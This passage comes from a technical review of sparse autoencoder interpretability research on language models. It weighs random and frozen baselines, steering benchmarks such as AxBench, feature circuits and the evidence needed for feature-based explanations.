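$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $\mathbf{z}$ is unchanged, so the result is still a sum of a few directions.

A real network also applies nonlinear functions, which may make its activations look even sparser. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of a small random MLP. The SAEs did almost as well when the MLP's input was Gaussian noise as when it was a sum of a few directions. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of their input or add to it. The control suggests that readable features require consistent embeddings, since scores fell to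 chance without them even though the rest of the model was fully trained.

A few of the high-scoring descriptions are hard to trust even as summaries of the text that activates the feature. One feature in a fully random model has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946, but in its listed examples it fires on the letters "cou", as in "couple". The description may fit other passages that the describer was given.

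Features in the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, but those in the random models stayed narrow. The trained model also had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which the group takes as a sign of more abstract features. A wide range alone is weak evidence of abstraction, since the control's features had the widest range.

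An early version of the paper suggested that SAEs provide "limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". The later version says the result shows only that a high average explanation score isn't enough to establish that SAEs find learned features in real models, not that they fail to find them. I think the later version is right, because the difference in spread suggests the SAEs did pick up something that training had added.

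### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In their main experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the *Frozen Decoder*, every feature has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
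- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder*, the directions start out random and can move a little during training. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the *Frozen Encoder*, the weights that determine what each feature responds to are random and fixed. The SAE still learns the features' directions and the threshold for firing.

The paper compares the full SAE with the best of the three baselines on each measure. The full SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the best baseline scored 0.87. On *probing*, which tests how well a single feature can classify texts by topic, sentiment and so on, the full SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.69. On causal editing, a test that changes the model's output, the full SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.73.

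No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
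| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Variance explained" is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Among the baselines, the Frozen Decoder did best on probing but poorly on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder did best on editing and reconstruction.

The probing result is the least surprising, because the test picks the feature that best separates two sets of texts, and among tens of thousands of features, some will do this fairly well by chance. When the test used five features instead of one, the full SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

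### The tie on causal editing

Explanation scores and probing don't involve the model's output, which is already a reason not to treat them as evidence of what the model uses. If random features score as well as learned ones on either, that is one more reason. Interventions are supposed to provide this evidence, but if an SAE with nearly random directions can change the model's output as precisely as a fully trained SAE can, successful editing doesn't show that an SAE has found the units the model works with.

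The editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city, without altering others. For example, the researchers copy some of the feature activations for "Tokyo" into a text about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

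The researchers choose which activations to copy by training a mask to select the features that work best. This may explain how a nearly random dictionary can succeed. Gemma's activation vector has only 2,304 dimensions, so with 73,728 directions to choose from, the mask may well select a combination that changes the country and little else, even if no single feature represents countries. The edit does change the output, but because the whole combination produces that change, it doesn't confirm the description of any one feature. Ablating a single feature, chosen in advance for its label, and comparing the result with matched controls is less prone to this problem because it doesn't involve searching for a combination that works.

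Only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the full SAE, so the tie is narrower than the headline figures suggest. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, since it would change none of the facts and so get half of the test right. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is close to that. The group repeated the test on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, and the baselines again came close to the full SAEs. But the full SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so these near-ties mainly show that editing hardly worked for any of them.

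### How much can a frozen SAE still learn?

One objection is that these baselines aren't really random, because each has parts that learn. The Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, which determines when each feature fires. Feature descriptions explain when a feature fires, so a good explanation score for this baseline wouldn't show that random features can score well. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer baseline for explanations because it fixes what each feature responds to. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

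The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which tied on editing, has more freedom than its name suggests. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a feature's random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length one, then training can move the feature to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction, which is just within the limit, and 0.6 with the useful direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. If several features learn the same $\mathbf{f}$ and fire together, their useful parts add up while their random parts partly cancel out.

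Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given direction is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. That rules out a close match with an arbitrary direction, but not a similarity of 0.6.

They also tried stricter limits, which address the objection more directly:

| Required similarity to the random start | Most a feature can align with a new direction | Probing | Causal editing |
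|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

(The second column follows from the same geometry as the example above.) Halving the room for learning lowered the editing score by only 0.05, so the SAE doesn't need directions that closely match anything meaningful. But even the strictest version allows far more alignment than chance, and freezing the directions completely lowered the score to 0.55. This test seems to require some learning in the directions, but only a modest amount.

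Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder may learn to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. If the baselines do work this way, they learn something about the model's activations, but not a set of individually meaningful features. The researchers argue that this distinction matters because people label individual features and use them to steer models.

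Comparing trained SAEs with fully random ones would avoid the objection. The group did this only informally, by looking at the images that activated features in CLIP, a vision model. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

Saying that the baselines "match" the full SAEs also overstates many of the results. Across three layers, with three training runs each, the full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They were better at reconstruction in all 30.

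But small gaps on these tests are hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, a standard set of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing method. Repeating a test on the same SAE with a different random seed changed the scores more than researchers had assumed. Even the most reliable test, another version of probing, had trouble separating variants of the same type of SAE. A gap of 0.03 may therefore be noise, and a tie may mean only that the test is too imprecise to detect a real difference. Either way, the score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features.

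### When the right answer is known

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they could check the features directly. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each set to the correct number of total and active features.

When some directions were much more common than others, as seems true in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

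An SAE can have good reconstruction and poor recovery because it can reconstruct much of the data from the common directions, without learning the rare ones that make up most of the dictionary. With the frequencies the group chose, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the true directions could be recovered. TopK SAEs may still be no more trustworthy than other types on real models, where their frozen baselines were about as competitive.

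The 7–9% comes from artificial data, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. The data were also more crowded, with one active direction for every 5 dimensions, compared with one active SAE feature for every 14 dimensions in the Gemma experiment. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder for SAEs. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, and the other SAE types did much worse.

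The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and concluded that SAEs, in their current state, "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version reports the exception for TopK and calls the findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence better supports this narrower conclusion, because the baselines test the scores and the artificial data may not resemble a real model's activations.

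### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

An interpretability score that can't tell learned features from random ones could still be useful if it predicted how well an SAE works in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this for steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs of five types and six levels of sparsity on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They gave each SAE a steering score and an interpretability score, which was based on how well descriptions of its features predicted where those features fire.

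For the steering score, they amplified a feature while the model responded to an instruction. A language model then rated the response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the feature's concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score combines the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero.

The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative for SAEs with 520 or more, but with only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level, this could easily be chance.

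Interpretability therefore predicts steering performance only weakly. Steering also worked badly overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. When most attempts fail, differences between SAEs may depend on a few successes, which would make any correlation harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that the correlation between steering scores and interpretability vanished ($\tau_b = -0.069$), and conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively.

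That conclusion is too strong, because the second correlation uses the percentage by which selecting features improved the steering score, rather than the score itself. An SAE that steered badly at first can show a large percentage gain and still end up worse than the others. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start with better scores, so we might expect them to gain less in percentage terms, even if they still steered better after the selection.

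The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the features with the best descriptions within an SAE are the best ones to steer with. Paulo and colleagues came closer to answering that by comparing individual features. They found a slight negative correlation between how well a feature's inputs could be described and how well its effects could be described.

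## Which features pass causal tests, and what can they be used for?

Some SAE features affect a model's output as their descriptions suggest. Researchers have used such features to correct a biased classifier and to change what a model writes about. They got the best results when they chose features at least partly by their effects on the output. Simpler methods without an SAE often work as well or better.

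### Finding the features behind a behaviour

Most of the studies so far began with a feature's activations or description and then tested its effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, began with a behaviour and searched for the features that cause it. To study how a model matches verbs to subjects, for example, they compared texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and scored the model's preference for "are" over "is". A feature's effect is the change in this score, $m$, from patching its activation on the second text into the first:

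$$\text{effect} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

They estimated this with a more accurate form of attribution, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations instead of using a single point:

$$\text{estimate} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a \,=\, a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{10}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}$$

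This corrects the estimate in the earlier example, where the output couldn't rise above 3 and feature B had an activation of 2 and a weight of 3. Ablating B lowers the output from 3 to 0, but ordinary attribution estimates no effect. The ten points run from 0 to 1.8, and the gradient is 3 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the other five. The average gradient is therefore 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, $-2$, gives the correct effect of $-3$.

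The features with large enough effects and the connections between them form a *sparse feature circuit*, which can also include SAE reconstruction errors. To test a circuit, the group held everything outside it at its average value and checked how well the model still chose verbs. About 100 features and error terms recovered most of the performance of Pythia-70M, the model that Enkhbayar used, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. Recovering half the performance with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

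That comparison makes the features look better than they should, because a single error term stands for a whole vector of unexplained activity, and removing the residual stream's error terms badly disrupted the model. The reverse test is more convincing. Ablating only a few of a circuit's features destroyed the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. Getting the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

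The group also read some of the circuits. In "The girls that the teacher sees", the verb that follows must agree with "girls", not "teacher". Both models had features that responded to the number of the first noun, features that marked the start or end of the clause in between, and features that promoted singular or plural verbs. But to get a circuit small enough to read, the group had to accept one that accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

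Crowdworkers rated the features in Pythia's circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen ones. Sarkar and Deka's small sample showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether features with large effects are generally easier or harder to describe.

### Correcting a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to remove a bias. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore score perfectly in training by learning gender instead of profession. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender more often than their profession.

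They found the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted. In Pythia, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, such as ones that promoted words associated with women. In Gemma, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They ablated these features, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The table gives the share of answers that matched each label on the balanced set. An unbiased classifier would match gender about 50% of the time.

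| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Irrelevant features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

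In Pythia, accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after retraining. The retraining result is the most impressive because the classifier didn't go back to using gender, even though doing so would have helped it fit the biased biographies.

So these features clearly had an effect, but the experiment is weaker evidence that their descriptions are correct. The group removed 43 of Gemma's 46 features, and any 43 chosen at random would have included at least 40 of the same ones. The random features in the table came from the SAEs as a whole, and most were probably inactive on any given biography. Ablating random features from the circuit would have been a better control.

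The group also used the balanced labels to pick the features that contributed most to the gender bias. This worked no better than human judgement in Pythia and only slightly better in Gemma. For similar reasons, we can't conclude much from this comparison. In Pythia, each method picked 55 features from the same set of 67, so at least 43 of the features they picked were the same.

The task was also easier than it looked. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too, which made him less confident that the method would work on more complicated biases. He still thinks the method addresses a problem that few other techniques can.

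### Small sets of features that a task depends on

Hoang and Chatterjee chose features by how reliably they fired during a task, and then tested whether the model needed them. They used Gemma 2 2B, three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, and four tasks that the model has to solve from information in the prompt:

- *Copying*: the prompt repeats a string of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
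- *Labelling*: the model has to give the word that the prompt pairs with certain trigger words.
- *Rules*: the model has to complete a rule about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a", after seeing examples.
- *Translation*: the model has to translate a single word after seeing examples.

For each task and SAE, they selected every feature that fired at the end of at least 90% of the prompts and did so consistently across different versions of the task. This gave sets of 4 to 78 features. On prompts the model normally answered correctly, they ablated all the features in a set together and kept the reconstruction error. As controls, they ablated 20 sets of the same size, made up of other features with similar firing rates and strengths. Each cell gives the accuracy after ablating the selected features, followed by the average for the controls.

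| Task | Standard (ReLU) SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labelling | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and always by more than with the controls. In the TopK SAE, ablating nine features cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. This is strong evidence that the model depends on information carried by these feature sets, although some features in a set may not matter.

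The controls must have fired less consistently during the task than the selected features, because every feature that met the thresholds was already in the selected set. This imperfect match is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but it might explain the smallest, such as the 2.6 points for copying with the standard SAE.

The experiment also doesn't show what the features do. Four of the five TopK features selected for copying were also among the nine selected for labelling. Hoang and Chatterjee suggest that such features help the model learn from its prompt in general. They might also have a broader role, such as marking the point where an answer should begin. Ablating them on unrelated text would help distinguish these possibilities.

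A feature that the model depends on may still be useless for steering, because few features have the same effect everywhere. Ablating one of the selected features shifted the model's logits in roughly the same direction every time in only 3 of 239 cases. Among features that help the model place cities in the right country, the same was true of only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" from one prompt and "car" from another has to promote a different word each time.

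### Input features and output features

Features that respond clearly to a concept often fail to make the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain this by distinguishing *input features*, which reflect the tokens that activate them, from *output features*, which promote particular tokens in the model's output.

They give each feature a score for each role. Both scores use a list, $\ell$, of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most. They get this list with the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from inside the model into token scores as if it were the model's final state. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, $T$, that are also on the list:

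$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability. The output score, $S_{\text{out}}$, is the increase in $P$ due to the amplification. A score near 1 means that the feature can make the model almost certain to write one of the listed tokens next.

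Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that few had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and in the layers between, both scores were usually low.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 is an input feature, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the word "primary" had just appeared. Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its direction promotes words for hair. When it was amplified by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

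Even a feature with two high scores can steer the model in an unexpected way. Feature 6820 in layer 18 responds to "contact", and its direction also favours that token most. But amplifying the feature made the model write "lenses" over and over. The feature seems to act as a signal to later layers that the current word is "contact", so they predict the word that often follows it.

These scores don't quite show that features with clear descriptions can't steer. The input score is high only if the tokens that activate a feature are the same ones its direction promotes. A feature that fired reliably on questions about shampoo and promoted the word "hair" would have an input score of zero, even though it would be easy to describe when it fires. A feature that gradually changed the tone of a whole paragraph could have a low output score, because the test measures only the effect on the next token.

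Still, the output score is a useful filter. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 listed tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. Some of this gain is to be expected, because the score and the test both measure whether amplifying a feature promotes its listed tokens.

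### The dispute over steering

A fairer test is to choose a concept in words and have a separate judge score the result. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, *AxBench*, and found that SAEs did badly on it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B from descriptions of SAE features on the public website Neuronpedia. They tried to make the model include each concept while it followed an ordinary instruction. As in Wang and colleagues' steering test, a language model rated each response for concept, instruction-following and fluency, giving a combined score from 0 to 2.

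They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
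| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

*Difference in means* is a simple method that takes the model's average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks, though SAEs steered better than linear probes and several other trained methods.

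The table also shows that a method's detection performance is a poor predictor of its steering performance. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features made concept detection much better but steering slightly worse. Linear probes were almost the best at detection but among the worst at steering.

Wu and colleagues thought poor labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores, because automatic descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Both replies to AxBench support the idea that the choice of features matters, but neither is a like-for-like comparison.

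Arad and colleagues kept the AxBench concepts and scoring for the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, but dropped features with low output scores. A minimum output score of 0.1 gave the best results.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

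Arad and colleagues' claim of a two- to threefold improvement is correct relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total gain came from repeating the experiment, before any filtering. They suggest this may be because they drew different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable.

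Filtering also changes what the SAE score measures. The filtered score covers only concepts whose feature passed, while the other methods' scores are averages over all the concepts. It therefore shows how well an SAE can steer when it has a suitable feature, but the SAE may not have one for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B and matched an SAE feature to a tag if the feature fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom did so in other posts. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also used sparser SAEs than Wu and colleagues, with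 only about ten active features per token, though their comparison suggests that this made little difference.

On several forums, their features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true of difference in means but not of prompting. The comparison with LoRA is doubtful because they took its score from AxBench and didn't test it on the new concepts. Prompting scored better with the new, simpler labels than with the old ones, so LoRA might have too. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

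Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They list this as another change from AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for every feature. But Wu and colleagues wrote that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this may not be a change. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose the strength, which should make the choice more reliable.

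Their most interesting result is that filtering by output score hardly mattered. Features they had matched to tags using activations alone still steered fairly well. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who conclude that activations do little to predict which features will steer. The difference may come from matching features to whole posts. A feature counted as a match only if it fired on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which favours features for a topic over features for a single word. If so, the problem may be describing features from a few top tokens, more than using activations.

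In one of the study's examples of successful steering, the model had an "alcohol" feature amplified. It correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5 out of 2. In another, with a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero for ignoring the question. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in practice than prompting. They think its value is in research, where it can confirm that a label describes something the feature causes.

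### Steering one concept without moving others

AxBench measures whether the intended concept appears, but not whether other concepts change along with it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences in which they controlled the voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences.

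By the usual measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Simple classifiers kept improving noticeably until they used at least ten features.

The group then steered with the highest-attribution feature for each value of each concept, such as positive sentiment. They measured the results with classifiers that predict all four concepts from the model's last layer. Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also moved unrelated ones. They defined *selectivity* as the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in the other concepts.

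Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for nearly all the SAEs, so the side effects totaled three to four times the intended effect. That total covers every value of the other three concepts, so a typical single side effect was smaller than the intended one. A few features were much more selective. The most selective feature of a TopK SAE in Gemma scored 1.21, which means its intended effect was larger than all its side effects combined.

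The side effects were at least predictable, because steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a feature for positive sentiment also raises the classifier's score for past tense by 1, and a feature for past tense raises it by 3. Using both would raise it by about 4. The features don't interfere with each other, but the sentiment feature still affects the tense score. Mueller and colleagues conclude that even if two features occupy separate parts of the activation space, we can't infer that their effects are separate.

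Their main experiments fixed each feature at five times its highest normal activation, which probably pushed the model well outside its usual range. They also measured side effects with classifiers and didn't check whether readers would notice a change in the text. The results are therefore better evidence that steering well-separated features can have side effects than of how severe those effects are in everyday steering.

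### Known concepts and unknown ones

Mueller and colleagues found that classifiers trained on labelled sentences were much better than SAEs at identifying the four concepts, and they recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows what they are looking for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar view earlier in 2025. In one of its tests, ordinary linear probes could recognize harmful intent in prompts unlike those they were trained on, while classifiers that used a few SAE features did much worse.

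In an online discussion with Marks, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that this test was only one reason for losing confidence in SAEs. Attempts at other practical tasks had also failed, including making a model forget specific knowledge. SAEs also had many faults, such as absorption, missing features and low sensitivity. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, except for those that used SAEs to discover something new.

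That exception underlies an argument that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If we already know which concept we want, we can collect examples and train a method to find exactly that, whereas an SAE gives us only its closest feature. A large dictionary of features with readable descriptions can help us find concepts we haven't thought of, for which we can't collect examples. It also matters less if a feature has no effect, as long as its description suggests an idea we can test another way.

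For example, Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text by what Pythia-70M seemed to be doing when it predicted the next token, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. The circuit for one group, made up of sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3", suggested that what had appeared to be a single skill was two. Some features handled counting in general, while others detected that a particular word had appeared earlier with a number and copied that number forward.

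Other methods compete with SAEs at discovery too. Marks pointed out that searching the training data by meaning had done well in an exercise where researchers had to work out what was wrong with a model. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering, which can suggest patterns in data without identifying the true categories. This participant thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better ideas than methods that only need to query the model.

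Marks also disagreed that discovery is the main use. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery, and thought more would come from cases where we know the concept but have no data that isolates it. In the biographies of male professors and female nurses, for instance, no labelled example separates gender from profession, so an ordinary probe can't learn to distinguish them, but someone who reads the features can. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often in practice, since people could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

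Marks argued that the harmful-intent result doesn't show that the SAEs failed to divide up the activations correctly, because even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better than ordinary probes. Another commenter noted that the model may have its own concept that overlaps with harmful intent but differs from the one people used to label the prompts. A probe trained on those labels will find the human concept, while an SAE might find the model's. The probe would then be better at predicting the labels, but the SAE feature might be better at predicting what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing this by checking which better predicts whether the model will refuse a request.

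## What evidence should a feature-based explanation carry?

An explanation that names an SAE feature usually makes several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim. In paraphrase, their scheme is:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature means X | X fits hand-picked texts on which the feature fires | X predicts where the feature fires, and where it doesn't, on new text | X also holds up against near-misses and counterexamples, and fits this feature better than similar ones |
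| The feature predicts Y | The two correlate in the data used for training | The feature predicts Y on new data, with a sensible baseline for comparison | The result carries over to other kinds of data, the baseline had the same labels to learn from, and someone has ruled out confounders and leaked answers |
| The model uses the feature | The feature fires alongside a behaviour, or a poorly controlled edit changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changing the text's meaning has the predicted effect too, and there are controls for reconstruction error and for other pathways |
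| The feature can control the model | A few chosen successes | Steering beats a baseline, with checks on the model's other abilities | The baseline had equally careful tuning, and the tests cover robustness, side effects and how long the effect lasts |

Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper. Hoang and Chatterjee's ablations are good evidence that Gemma uses the features they selected, but little evidence of what those features mean. Enkhbayar's 129 features belong in the second row, with a grade of weak because all the evidence for them comes from the same 4,096 sentences. That grade is a little harsh, since the knockoff test partly guards against chance correlations.

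The scheme doesn't account for how many features a researcher searched through before finding this one, the problem that false discovery control addresses. It also doesn't account for the size of the effect. The error-predicting features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected did significantly better than their controls, but corrected a wrong answer only about once in 530 attempts.

### "The model called this review positive because feature F fired"

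Suppose a model classifies the review "A slow start, but the last hour is delightful" as positive. Someone explains this by saying that feature F, labelled "praise for a film", fires strongly on "delightful". Each part of that explanation needs a different test.

| Part of the sentence | Test |
|---|---|
| "The model called … positive" | Measure the model's own preference for "positive" over "negative", not the prediction of a probe trained on its activations |
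| "this review" | Edit the feature on this review, because an average over thousands of reviews can hide opposite effects |
| "feature F", meaning praise | Try praise in other words, and texts that contain "delightful" without praising the film |
| "fired" | Compare F's activation here with its activation on negative reviews |
| "because" | Ablate F, keep the reconstruction error, and compare the result with ablating similar features |

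The third test depends on what the label describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a word needn't respond when the word changes, whereas a feature for a grammatical pattern should. A feature for praise should therefore fire on "I didn't want it to end" but not on "I was delighted when it ended". If it fires only on the second, F probably detects pleasant words, and the explanation is wrong about the model even if ablating F changes the answer.

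The hardest claim to support is that the model called a review positive because of feature F. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 2.0 higher than the logit for "negative". Ablating F lowers this lead to 1.4, while ablating similar features lowers it by only 0.1 on average. F clearly contributed, but the model would still have called the review positive without it. If those were the only two possible answers, the probability of "positive" would have fallen from 88% to 80%. It would be more accurate to say that F supplied about 0.6 logits of the 2.0-logit lead.

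If ablating F had done nothing, another feature might have compensated for its loss, so the next step would be to ablate F together with the features most likely to compensate.

We can also change the review itself. Suppose that replacing "delightful" with "dreary" turns F off and moves the lead from 2.0 to −1.5, a change of 3.5. We then give F the activation it had on the original review and leave everything else as it is in the "dreary" version. If the lead rises from −1.5 to −1.0, restoring F recovers 0.5 of the 3.5, or about 14%. This test is less artificial than amplifying F because it uses an activation that F has on real text. It also shows that most of the word's influence reached the answer through something other than F, which the original explanation leaves out.

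### How much does the explanation leave out?

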